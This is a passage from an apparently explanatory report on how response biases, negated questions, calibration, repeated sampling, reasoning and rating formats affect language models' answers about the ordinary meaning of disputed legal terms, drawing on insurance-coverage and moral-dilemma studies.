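| Reads it as "covered" | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the model answered the same question twice, so the subtraction removes its interpretation of the case as if it were bias. This would happen however strongly the model favoured coverage.

A user could at least recognize an estimate of exactly zero as a warning. In practice, the answer-word pull will differ a little between the two wordings. If it is −0.9 on the direct question and −0.7 on the reversed one, the estimate is −0.1 for every case, and every policyholder is classified as not covered, regardless of their policy.

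Purushothama and colleagues found evidence of such misreadings when they compared the models with the insurance survey. On the plain question, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama matched the survey moderately well, and its probabilities explained 52 percent of the variation between scenarios. On "is John not covered?" and on the form that asks about disagreement with the negated statement, the correlation was negative. The more people thought a loss was covered, the lower the model's probability of "covered" was after the researchers converted its answers into verdicts. This negative correlation explained 18 percent of the variation in one of these forms.

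A constant pull toward one answer word could not do this, because it would leave the order of the scenarios unchanged. Probably the model often answered as though a negation were missing. Purushothama and colleagues found no reliable pattern in which models, question forms or scenarios were affected, so success with one reversed wording does not guarantee success with another.

A user can test whether a model misreads the reversed question, without an answer key, by asking both the direct and reversed questions about a varied set of cases. For example, suppose planting a hedge and repairing a car have readings of +3 and −3 for "landscaping", and the answer-word pull is −0.9. The direct question then gives answer scores of +2.1 and −3.9. If the model understands the reversed question, the scores swap to −3.9 and +2.1. If it overlooks the "not", they stay the same. Over a few dozen cases, plotting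 the reversed scores against the direct scores should give points close to a line that slopes down. If the line slopes up, the model is treating the two as the same question, and the reversed form should be dropped instead of averaged in.

A model that passes the test on clear cases may still occasionally misread a disputed one. The agreement rule gives some protection, because a model that strongly favours coverage and misses the "not" will give opposite verdicts, and the user will get no verdict instead of a false one. Lettered options can also reverse the answers without negating the question. Both versions contain the same two statements in a different order, so the model processes the same statements each time.

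### When opposite questions are not exact opposites

Even a model that interprets both questions correctly may reasonably answer "no" to both. Someone might hesitate to call a skateboard a vehicle and also hesitate to say it isn't one. The additive model assumes that any support for one verdict counts against the other, which is doubtful for vague terms.

The choice of opposite affected the results in Huang's follow-up experiment. When the reversed question proposed the other course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", Claude Haiku 4.5's pull towards "no" grew from −0.40 to −0.58, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from −0.70 to −0.85. The stance recovered from their yes/no answers moved closer to zero. The answers don't show how much of the extra "no" was response bias and how much was a reasonable objection to both courses.

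Suppose the skateboard scores −0.6 on "is it a vehicle?" and −0.4 on "is it not a vehicle?", after averaging over answer orders. Half the difference is −0.1, so the verdict is "not a vehicle". Half the sum is −0.5. If clear cases such as buses and picnic tables give a half-sum of only −0.1, the skateboard has an extra pull of −0.4 towards "no". This pull may come from a stronger response bias on close cases, or from the model treating neither description as quite right. Subtraction removes the pull in either case, so the half-sum is worth reporting alongside the verdict.

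Users can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the opposite carefully. "Is John not covered?" is a better reversal than "Is John's claim excluded?", because a loss can fall outside a policy without any exclusion applying to it. "Do you disagree that John is covered?" has a similar weakness, since someone who can't decide neither agrees nor disagrees. Replacing "landscaping" with a rival category such as "construction" is worse, because digging a pit and building retaining walls could be both, and answering "yes" to both questions would then be consistent.

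## Models that hide their probabilities or reason before answering

Most of the corrections so far start from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first token after the cue. Users of current chatbots often can't get these probabilities, because the provider may not release them. Many systems also write out a *chain of reasoning* before they answer. The probabilities would then be little help even if released, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the answer token.

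### The answer token after a chain of reasoning

Suppose a model's reasoning about the trampoline concludes that the work was not landscaping, so John has no cover. After that text, "no" is almost the only sensible answer, and the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.001, which makes the answer score ln(0.001 / 0.999), or −6.9. In another run, the reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion and the score is +6.9. Neither score shows that the case is close for the model.

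The probability that matters is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model could have written:

p(yes) = Σ p(r) × p(yes | r), over every possible chain r

If 42 percent of the chains conclude that John is covered, p(yes) is 0.42 × 0.999 + 0.58 × 0.001, or about 0.42. Nearly all the uncertainty is about which conclusion the reasoning will reach, so the final token's probability no longer reflects it.

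Calibration on that token can fail without warning. If every score in a batch is either +6.9 or −6.9, and both occur, the average lies between the two, so subtracting it never changes an answer. Subtracting the score of a filler such as "N/A" can do more damage. If the model reasons that "N/A" is not a vehicle, the filler also scores −6.9, and subtracting that raises every "no" in the batch to about zero. Tiny differences between runs then decide those answers.

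### Estimating the probabilities from repeated runs

The usual substitute for hidden token probabilities is to ask the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and count the answers. If the model answers "yes" in 42 of 100 runs and "no" in the other 58, the estimate of p(yes) is 0.42 and the answer score is ln(42 / 58), or −0.32. These estimates can go into any of the earlier formulas.

Huang estimated all the yes/no probabilities in the moral-dilemma study this way, and checked the method on two open models whose token probabilities are available. For Nemotron-3-Nano, the frequencies matched the token probabilities almost exactly. Qwen3.6's sampled answers were slightly more one-sided than its token probabilities, giving scores about 1.1 times as large.

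The temperature has to be 1 for this to work. At 0.5, every score doubles, and a model with a p(yes) of 0.42 would answer "yes" in only about 35 percent of runs. According to Huang, the interfaces for reasoning models reject any temperature except the default of 1.

Counting introduces sampling error. With n runs, the standard error of the estimated probability is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

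The next table gives its size when p(yes) is near one half and the corresponding error in the answer score, about 2 / √n.

| Runs | Standard error of p(yes) | Standard error of the answer score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 100 runs, an estimate of 42 percent has a 95 percent interval from about 32 to 52 percent, so the user can't rule out that the model slightly favours "yes".

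Calibrating with a filler adds a second error, because the filler's score is now an estimate too. In the earlier example, a filler could make the model's plain and negated answers about John agree only if it scored between −0.32 and −0.20. That range is 0.12 wide, but 100 runs of the filler give a standard error of 0.20. Reducing the error to 0.03 would take about 4,400 runs of the filler alone.

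Averaging over question forms does not reduce precision. If a user asks each of the four combinations of polarity and printed order 100 times, the standard error of the reading is 0.10, the same as for 400 runs of a single form, and the answer-word and position biases also cancel. It therefore makes sense to spread a fixed number of calls over many forms. For most of the Claude configurations, Huang ran 48 yes/no prompts per dilemma, eight times each.

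Each run also has to start fresh, with nothing added to the prompt. Huang first collected answers from Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added context. The model's stances, on a scale from −1 to +1, differed by an average of 0.34 from those Huang later collected directly. A judge who types a question into a chat app has the same problem, and may not know what the app adds.

### When every run gives the same answer

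If a model never answers "yes" in 100 runs, p(yes) could still be as high as about 3 percent, because the 95 percent upper limit after n runs without a "yes" is roughly 3 / n. At that confidence level, the answer score is below about −3.5, but the runs don't show how far below. The score also can't be calculated directly from the observed frequency, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

A common fix adds 0.5 to the count of each answer. When one answer never appears, this gives a score of ln(0.5 / 100.5), or −5.3, after 100 runs, but only −3.0 after 10. Because the score depends on the number of runs, it is unsuitable for averaging with other scores. The mean probability of "covered" is still well defined and is the safer rule here.

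Whether this is a problem depends on the model's answers. If the model always answers "no" to "is John covered?" and "yes" to "is John not covered?", both answers mean that he isn't covered, so any response bias is too weak to matter in this case.

If a model always answers "no" to both the plain question and the negated one, "covered" has a frequency of 0 on one form and 1 on the other. The average is one half, which gives the user no verdict. Token probabilities might have provided one. Suppose the true scores are −9 on the plain question and −11 on the negated one. Half the difference is +1, so the model's reading favours coverage. But the first score corresponds to about one "yes" in 8,000 runs and the second to one in 60,000, so a user who can only count answers would never see the difference. More runs won't help, and the user has to ask in some other way.

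Identical answers are common even at a temperature of 1. Huang asked models for numerical ratings and repeated each prompt four or five times. For 40 percent of the prompts, all the ratings were identical. The share ranged from under 10 percent to 79 percent, depending on the model and its settings.

### What reasoning does to the biases

Reasoning makes the bias harder to measure but might also reduce it, because a model that has already written out its conclusion only needs to find the word that expresses it. Huang's data allow a comparison, since they cover the same models with different amounts of reasoning.

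The biggest biases shrank. The contrast between the "approve" and "oppose" questions moved towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 4.5 started at −0.91, so it still had a contrast of about −0.2, which means it answered "yes" to only about 40 percent of the questions.

In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not measurably change the pull towards the word "no". However, Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and this model's position pull was drifting around that time even when the settings stayed the same. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to drift.

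The same comparison shows that data can easily be lost when answers are read from text. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 often printed its answer in bold with a full stop, and Huang's strict reading rule rejected 2,400 of 6,912 answers. All but one of the rejected answers could be recovered. The rule rejected more answers on close dilemmas, where biases have the most influence, so dropping them could have distorted the result. The fall in position pull was about the same with and without them, though.

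The GPT models showed no steady improvement in the contrast. The table gives Huang's results at three reasoning settings.

| Model and measure | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, contrast | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, contrast | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment | +0.42 | +0.32 | +0.22 |

With the letters A and B as answers, Luna's share of affirmative answers fell from about 71 to 61 percent when it reasoned first. Testing Luna only by reversing the question would have suggested that reasoning had no effect. Huang's rewording of the reversed question had already greatly reduced Luna's verdict attachment without reasoning, but Huang did not test that rewording on Luna with reasoning. The fall from 0.42 to 0.22 may therefore not carry over to other wordings.

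Haiku's results suggest that reasoning can reduce flips by making a model more decisive, which leaves fewer close cases for the bias to tip. In Huang's formula, Haiku's m for the answer word (the shift in stance) shrank by 59 percent with reasoning, from −0.42 to about −0.17, so the form decided the verdict in a much narrower band of cases. But s (the width of the transition between verdicts) shrank too, and m/s, the constant that the bias adds to the answer score, went from −1.11 to −1.21. On a dilemma where Haiku is exactly undecided, it would endorse the rule-breaking course about 25 percent of the time without reasoning and 23 percent with it when "yes" expresses that choice. The bias was therefore as strong as before in the close cases that remained, which may well include disputes over a word.

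Reasoning can also increase yes/no biases. Of the two open models, Qwen3.6 gave much more consistent ratings across wordings when it reasoned, but Nemotron-3-Nano's ratings became no more consistent and its biases grew.

A model may not reason even when the user selects a reasoning setting. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on 99.1 percent of calls, Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5 percent and Luna on 60.5 percent. Even when Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven. A report on a disputed word should therefore give both the setting and the number of reasoning tokens used.

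### GPT-5 on the insurance scenarios

The most relevant evidence on meaning questions comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (Petersen and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the insurance study. Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning on materials based on the same scenarios and collected new human judgments for comparison. Like the original study, theirs varied the question systematically, but it used fewer forms of the question. According to Purushothama and colleagues, two of whom worked on both studies, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still did not correlate well enough with people's.

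The standard of comparison is not very high. In the original study's best match, GPT-4's probabilities on the plain yes/no form explained 60 percent of the variation between scenarios in the share of people who favoured coverage. Purushothama and colleagues call this moderate at best. They also cite Martínez (2025), who compared GPT-4 with laypeople on questions from decided US cases and found that it agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent. Martínez considers this encouraging, since judges and laypeople often disagree too. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time, without any indication of when.

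A model's answers can be robust to changes in wording and still differ from most people's, because the model may reason its way to the same unusual reading every time. In the case of the sculptor's bathtub, a model could reason that a tub is inside the house and is therefore an "internal source". It would then find her covered under every question form, while 83 percent of the survey's respondents did not. None of the corrections for response bias would help, because the question's wording did not produce the verdict.

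Reasoning might even encourage such readings, because a chain of reasoning tends to start from definitions, while the question is how ordinary speakers understand the phrase without much thought. This is a conjecture, and the finding covers only one model and one kind of contract.

### Ratings in place of yes or no

A user can avoid the words "yes" and "no" by asking the model for a rating, say from 0 to 10, of how well "landscaping" describes the trampoline job. A single rating can show that a case is close, even if the model gives the same rating every time.

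The idea has some history in research on legal meaning. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether various objects, such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard, are vehicles. They ran each prompt 100 times to get a distribution of replies rather than a single best answer. They compared the results with a survey in which the legal scholar Kevin Tobia had put the same questions to about 2,800 English speakers. The prompt that best matched the survey asked for the model's belief on a graded scale of agreement. However, they chose that prompt because it matched, so the selection partly explains the good match. The model is also long out of date.

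Ratings have their own form biases, for example towards high numbers. Huang balanced these by varying the scale (0–10 or 0–100), the wording (three versions), which end of the scale meant "acceptable", and which of the two courses of action the model rated. That makes 24 prompts per dilemma. After converting every rating to a number from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most acceptable, Huang computed

stance = average rating of one course − average rating of the other

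For the trampoline, suppose the model rates "John is covered" at 7 out of 10 when 10 means full agreement, and at 4 when 10 means full disagreement. These convert to agreement scores of 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.65. If "John is not covered" averages 0.45 in the same way, the stance is 0.65 − 0.45 = +0.20, a weak preference for coverage.

In Huang's data, the stance, measured from −1 to +1, typically varied by about 0.14 between equivalent prompts. This is much less than the yes/no biases, which reached 0.9, but still large next to a stance of +0.20. Most of the variation came from the wording and from which end of the scale was "acceptable", and very little from using 0–100 instead of 0–10. If a user can run only a few prompts, it therefore makes sense to vary the wording and the direction of the scale first.

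A user who wants a verdict also has to convert the rating into one. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises this problem for ratings of consent, fairness and legal obligation. A model's ratings may rise and fall with the same facts as people's, but its "4" may not mean the same as a person's "4", and policymakers would probably rely on the absolute levels. Comparing the ratings of opposite verdicts, as Huang did, gives the scale a natural zero, but ordinary speakers may not start saying "covered" at that point.

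Repeated ratings from a model also don't resemble a poll. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers mostly followed people's but varied less, and tended to favour the government and corporations. On 19 of the questions, the models gave systematically higher or lower answers than people did, mostly by moderate amounts, but on four the gap was extreme. On a question about detaining immigrants, for example, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94 percent of the time. If 100 runs of a model all rate the trampoline between 6 and 7, that narrow range may not indicate how much ordinary speakers disagree.

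### Free text and a second model

The other way to avoid a forced "yes" or "no" is to let the model state its conclusion in its own words and have a second model classify the reply. *The Generative Reasonable Person* uses a version of this method, with a language model and a set of fixed rules turning free-text answers into data. Huang tested the method in detail, using prompts that told the model to state the one course of action it would take and not to answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model, called the judge, then classified each reply as one of the two courses or as no clear commitment.

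Judges from two model families classified 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of them. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored, and in all 159 disagreements one judge found a clear decision and the other did not. Reversing the order of the judge's options changed none of 2,257 decisions, and giving the options neutral labels changed none of 1,123. The median correlation between the decisions and the graded ratings was 0.87 across the dilemmas.

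The agreement between judges shows that they could read the replies, but not that the replies were unbiased. A question's wording can still suggest an answer even if the model can answer freely. The correlation of 0.87 also does not rule out a constant bias in either method, just as it did not for the balanced yes/no questions. The two judges are not fully independent checks either, since one comes from the same company as several of the tested models.

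Huang also classified 120 difficult replies by hand without seeing the judges' labels. When Huang and a judge both found a clear decision, they disagreed on its direction only once. Huang agreed with one judge 88 percent of the time, and with the other 78 percent of the time, on whether a reply contained a clear decision.

That weak point could matter much more for disputed words than for moral dilemmas. Huang's prompts required a decision, and models nearly always made one. But when Judge Newsom's clerk asked Bard about the trampoline, it replied that the answer depended on the definition. "It depends" can be a sensible answer to a meaning question, and people in the insurance survey could choose "can't decide", so a user should keep these replies as a separate category. If 45 of 100 replies favour coverage, 25 oppose it and 30 don't commit, dropping the last group would raise support for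 coverage from 45 to 64 percent.

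## How much of the instability the corrections remove

No published study seems to have reported the flip rate for yes/no questions about meaning before and after these corrections. Any estimate therefore relies on indirect evidence, the closest of which comes from multiple-choice tests.

### Flip rates on multiple-choice tests

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated each question, moving the options round one place each time, until every option had appeared under every letter. They counted a flip if the model did not choose the same option every time, whatever its letter. They compared two corrections on the same questions. The first, as in PriDe, divides each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter, estimated on 5 percent of the questions. The second, a form of order averaging,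 multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the option with the largest product.

Order averaging and dividing by the letter preference each roughly halved how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. But order averaging also removed about a third of the flips, while dividing by the letter preference removed almost none.

A correction can remove a leaning and leave the flips because common bias scores mix two things, which Ok and colleagues separate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions in both printed orders. It gives the same verdict both times on 70 of them. On the other 30 it picks the same position both times, the first answer in 24 cases and the last in 6. With two answers, their formula becomes

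excess of first-position answers over one half = flip rate × excess among the flipping cases

which here is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so the model picks the first answer 59 percent of the time. Now suppose a correction shifts the threshold until 15 of the flipping cases favour the first position and 15 the last. The excess is 0.30 × 0 = 0, and the model looks unbiased, but the printed order still decides 30 verdicts.

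Removing the average bias can leave the number of flips almost unchanged when the bias differs between questions. Some answers stop flipping, but others start to flip because the average bias had been hiding a bias in the opposite direction. The near-zero reduction in flips suggests that much of the order effect on these benchmarks was specific to individual questions.

The one-third reduction was measured on questions with at least three options, so it does not carry over directly to yes/no questions. Two answers can be listed in only two orders, so averaging over both always gives a single verdict and automatically brings the flip rate to zero. A fair test would compare averages taken over entirely different forms of the question, such as the averaged verdicts on "is John covered?" and on a rewording of it.

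Answers were also more likely to flip when the model's two leading options were close in probability. In the median case, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable question from the same benchmark about 85 percent of the time. Disputed words may produce more close cases than a benchmark does, which would mean more flips both before and after correction.

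### A model with nothing left to read

Purushothama and colleagues did not correct their models' verdicts on the insurance scenarios, but their comparison with the survey indicates which models a correction could help. A threshold shift doesn't change how a model ranks the scenarios, so it helps only if the ranking already resembles people's. The researchers measured the resemblance with R², which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in people's support for coverage that can be predicted linearly from the model's probabilities.

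The answers from the instruction-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters are almost useless. They split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, as they would if the model always answered "yes" and always picked the same letter.

A model that always answers yes and always picks the same letter would split the same way across all nine forms whether that letter was A or B. The letter does matter on the five forms left after dropping the four most troublesome, where always picking A would give a three-to-two split and always picking B would give four to one. The tested model split four to one on 125 scenarios, so always answering yes and picking B fits both counts. However, the published totals don't show which forms got the minority answer, and other habits could produce the same numbers.

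If the model does follow such a rule, nearly all its instability is response bias, and averaging over a balanced set of forms would remove it. But its highest R² on any of the nine forms is 0.01. Suppose, generously, that all nine did that well in the same direction and that their errors were independent. Averaging would then raise R² to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 / 9) = 0.08

so the corrected verdicts would be consistent and would still reveal almost nothing about how people read the policies.

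### Where a shift could help

The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama is a more promising case. When the researchers asked whether it agreed that "John is not covered", nearly all its verdicts were "not covered". A model that always gave that verdict would agree with the survey's majority on 54 of the 138 scenarios, or 39 percent. But Llama's probabilities tended to rise and fall with people's support for coverage, with an R² of 0.26. They therefore contain some information about how the scenarios rank, but the threshold for turning them into verdicts is in the wrong place.

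A well-placed threshold might raise the tuned Llama's agreement with the majority on this form from about 40 percent to somewhere near 70. This estimate extrapolates from two other models, the base version of the same Llama and Ministral, which had R² values of 0.25 and 0.27 on their best question forms. With thresholds fitted to the survey, both agreed with the majority on 69 percent of the scenarios. The estimate also assumes that the user can find the right threshold.

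Shifting the threshold between yes and no cannot fix the same model's answers to "is John not covered?". Those answers correlated negatively with the survey, and any threshold leaves the scenarios in the wrong order.

GPT-4's correlation was also negative on the form about disagreement with the negated statement. This may explain why that form moved its probabilities far on average but unevenly. If a model misses one negation, its score changes sign, so a scenario scored +3 drops to −3, while one scored +0.1 barely moves. Subtracting a constant can't undo this. Reversing the verdicts could, but only if the model misread the form on every scenario, and Purushothama and colleagues found no predictable pattern in the misreadings.

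### Thresholds fitted to people's answers

For each model, Purushothama and colleagues took the question form that best matched the survey and fitted a threshold on Δ, the probability of "covered" minus the probability of "not covered". The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Best form | R² | Threshold for "covered" | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain | 0.60 | −0.25 | 83% |
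| Llama 70B, tuned | Plain | 0.52 | −0.28 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, tuned | Plain | 0.27 | −0.11 | 69% |
| Llama 70B, base | Options swapped | 0.25 | −0.17 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, tuned | Options | 0.20 | −0.36 | 67% |
| Gemma 7B, base | Plain | 0.10 | −0.10 | 59% |
| Llama 1B, tuned | Negated | 0.01 | +0.34 | 38% |
| Always "covered" | | | | 61% |

Like GPT-4's 83 percent, the other figures are probably somewhat inflated, because each threshold came from the same survey used to score the result. A user with a new dispute would have no survey from which to set the threshold.

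The figures may be too low because the researchers did not choose the threshold that gave the most agreement. Instead, they fitted a straight line to the scenarios and put the threshold where the line predicts that half of people favour coverage. Some of the resulting agreement rates are below 61%, which any model could reach with a threshold low enough to label every scenario "covered".

The thresholds are also poor estimates of response bias. A best-fit line passes through the averages, so

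threshold = average Δ − (average human share − 0.5) / slope

where the slope is how much the human share rises per unit of Δ. GPT-4's slope is 0.26. If, to take an invented figure, people favoured coverage 56 percent of the time on average, a model with this slope and an average Δ of exactly zero would get a threshold of −0.06 / 0.26, or −0.23. That is nearly GPT-4's value, and it would arise without any pull towards "no". A threshold below zero may therefore reflect how often people favoured coverage, and not a fault in the model.

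GPT-4's line is also quite flat. It predicts that about 30 percent of people would say a loss is covered when GPT-4 puts all its probability on the loss not being covered (Δ = −1), and about 82 percent when GPT-4 puts all its probability on the loss being covered (Δ = 1).

The effect of the shift itself is unknown because the researchers don't report the uncorrected agreement, but their verdict counts put an upper limit on it. On the plain form, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama answered "covered" in 59 scenarios, while the majority favoured coverage in 84. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 25 scenarios, so the uncorrected agreement was at most 82 percent. With the fitted threshold, agreement is 79 percent, so the shift could have raised agreement a lot or lowered it slightly.

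For GPT-4, the shift could change only the scenarios with a Δ between −0.25 and zero. If "covered" and "not covered" together had nearly all the probability, this band corresponds to answer scores from −0.51 to zero. GPT-4's probabilities on this form ranged from 0 to 1, so the band may have contained few scenarios, and most of the 83 percent may have been present before the correction.

The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama allows one before-and-after comparison. On the plain form, it answered that nobody was covered, so it agreed with the majority on 39 percent of the scenarios. On the lettered form with a fitted threshold, it agreed on 67 percent. The form and the threshold changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the researchers needed the survey to choose both.

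Martínez found, without fitting a threshold, that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of his questions. Agreement rose to 83 percent when he left out questions without a clear majority, which suggests that some of the disagreement falls on questions that divide people too. The difference between his 78 percent and the insurance study's 83 percent doesn't measure what a threshold adds, because the two studies used different questions and different people.

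No correction for response bias can remove the uncertainty in the human majorities. With about 30 respondents per insurance scenario, the standard error of an even split is 9 percentage points, so a different sample could easily produce the opposite majority. Even a model with perfect knowledge of ordinary usage would disagree with some of those majorities.

The insurance figures could also be too high because the models may have seen the survey data during training. The data came out in 2023, and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for every model except GPT-2.

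### Leaving out the worst forms

A user can drop a troublesome question form instead of correcting it. But even without the four forms whose verdicts most often differed from the majority, the remaining five all gave the same verdict in only a third of model-scenario pairs. Unanimity is a strict standard, because a single differing verdict breaks it. The next table therefore shows the share of all verdicts that contradicted the majority of the same model's verdicts on the same scenario, calculated from the published counts.

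| | Nine forms | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 7% |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 44% | 22% |
| All 15 models | 32% | 17% |
| Coin tosses | 36% | 31% |

By this measure, dropping four forms removed nearly half of the instability overall and more than half of GPT-4's. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the researchers chose to drop the forms whose answers disagreed most with the rest. But if the answers were random, having fewer forms would reduce instability only from 36 to 31 percent, so most of the change probably reflects how badly the models handled those four.

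These shares also limit how many of the verdicts can be right, even without an answer key. Either the minority or the majority verdicts on a scenario are wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts is at least as large as the minority. Averaged over all the models, at most 68 percent of the verdicts can be right on the nine forms and 83 percent on the five forms. For GPT-4, the limits are 82 and 93 percent.

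Ok and colleagues derive a similar limit in the other direction. With two answers and two orders,

flip rate ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

so a model that is right 90 percent of the time can flip on at most 20 percent of cases. The reverse does not hold, since a model that gives everyone the same verdict has no flips and may be wrong about nearly half of them. In their experiments, order averaging reduced flips partly by making models settle on the same wrong option every time. They recommend reporting accuracy next to the flip rate for this reason, which is hard to do for a disputed word.

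### What remains after the bias is gone

Even a perfect correction for constant pulls would leave the remainder in the answer score, the part that is specific to one case in one question form. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for errors of this sort. For one case and one model at a fixed temperature, after averaging over V wordings with R repeats of each, the part of the error that comes from wording and repetition is

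error variance = (wording + case-by-wording + leftover) / V + repeat noise / (V × R)

where each term is a variance. The wording term is an effect that a wording has on every case alike, and a threshold shift can remove it. The case-by-wording term is an effect that the same wording has on one case and not on another. A threshold shift leaves it alone, but averaging over more wordings reduces both. Extra repeats reduce only the last term.

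Zhou and colleagues asked the smaller PaLM 2 whether one text implies another, using ten sets of answer words, including pairs of emoji, and ten prompt templates. With different answer words, accuracy ranged from 65 to 81 percent before batch calibration. Afterwards, nine of the ten sets scored between 78 and 84 percent, and the tenth scored 70. With different templates, accuracy ranged from 77 to 85 percent before calibration and from 81 to 88 percent after, so it rose a little but varied about as much. Changing the answer words mostly adds a constant bias, which calibration can subtract, while changing the template apparently affects some questions more than others.

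Average scores can make these effects look trivial, because effects specific to one question largely cancel over many questions. In Messing's test on general-knowledge questions, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent, and all the wording terms together accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score. In his test on safety ratings, repeat noise and leftover error were both large for single items, but each contributed less than half a percent to the variance of the average. Averaging over many questions doesn't help someone who is asking only about the trampoline.

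To see what this means for one verdict, suppose that a correction has removed every constant pull. The model's reading of the trampoline case is +0.4, and the remainder varies between forms with a standard deviation of 1. If the remainders are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of n forms has the wrong sign with probability

P(wrong) = Φ(−0.4 × √n)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. "Wrong" here means only that the verdict contradicts the model's own reading of the case. The table also gives the chance that two users with separate sets of forms get opposite verdicts.

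| Forms averaged | Wrong verdict | Two users disagree | Wrong verdict, correlated forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 | 21% | 33% | 27% |
| 16 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Removing the constant pull is still worthwhile. With an answer-word pull of −0.9, as in the earlier example, the direct question would give the wrong verdict 69 percent of the time and the reversed question 10 percent, and the two would disagree 65 percent of the time. A perfect correction would lower the disagreement rate to 45 percent. That removes about three tenths of the disagreements on this case, and only asking the question in more forms can remove the rest.

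How stable an answer is depends as much on how close the case is as on the correction method. If the reading were +3 instead of +0.4, a single corrected form would be wrong about once in 700 queries, so almost all the remaining instability comes from close cases.

The standard deviation of 1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the size of the remainder for questions about meaning. A value that large is plausible, since shuffling the examples in a prompt moved Qwen3-4B's margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts that Gao and Gao tested. Halving the standard deviation would help as much as using four times as many forms. If reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording, as it seems to have done for GPT-5 on the insurance scenarios, it may do so partly by reducing this standard deviation.

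Assuming a perfect correction is also optimistic. Huang points out that a single pair of forms gives only a noisy estimate of a model's yes/no bias, because incidental phrasing also affects the answers. Using an estimate from another prompt rarely works, as the low success rate in *RBCorr* showed.

#### Why similar forms help less

The last column of the table assumes that the remainders of any two forms have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of an average is then

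variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of one remainder and ρ is the correlation between two. As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first stays. With ρ at 0.25, an unlimited number of forms does no better than four independent ones.

Such correlations are likely, because differently worded prompts usually share details. If every prompt mentions the retaining walls, and that detail pushes the model towards "construction", all the scores shift in that direction. Some of that shift may properly belong to the model's reading. But if it comes from incidental phrasing that all the prompts repeat, averaging the scores won't remove it. Two users whose prompts share the phrase would also tend to get the same wrong verdict, so a low flip rate between them would be misleading.

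Question forms that differ more in structure should be closer to independent, but they are also more likely to change the question. Messing requires wordings that are averaged together to have the same task, content and answer format. By that rule, a lettered question and a plain yes/no question belong in separate averages. A freely written paraphrase of "landscaping" might not qualify at all, as with some of the 2,000 paraphrases in Choi's study. So one disputed word may have far fewer than sixteen usable, nearly independent forms.

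### Accuracy on a word-meaning task

One test in the calibration studies, Word-in-Context, has an answer key and asks directly about meaning. A model sees the same word in two sentences and decides whether it has the same sense in both. Zhou and colleagues used 638 of these questions. The first two results below are averages over five sets of solved examples, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the other two come from single runs.

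| PaLM 2 model and prompt | Before | After batch calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Small, one example per answer | 50.7% (0.6) | 61.1% (2.1) |
| Large, one example per answer | 51.4% (1.9) | 64.8% (8.6) |
| Medium, one example per answer | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| Small, no examples | 58.3% | 58.3% |

With examples in the prompt, batch calibration raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points, while calibration with a filler raised it by about four points on the large model and not at all on the small one. The batch calibration result is the best evidence that a threshold shift can make answers about word meaning more accurate, as well as more evenly split between yes and no.

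But the score also became less stable. Before the correction, the small model's accuracy hardly changed from one set of examples to another. After the correction, the large model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so it might be in the mid-fifties with one set of examples and above 70 percent with another. Judging the models by stability alone would therefore favor the uncorrected small model, even though it was no better than guessing.

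Much of the small model's gain may also have come from reversing a drop in its score caused by the examples. The model scored 58.3 percent without examples, 50.7 percent with one example per answer, and 61.1 percent after calibration. On those figures, nearly three quarters of the ten-point gain made up for the earlier drop, although a single run is an unreliable baseline.

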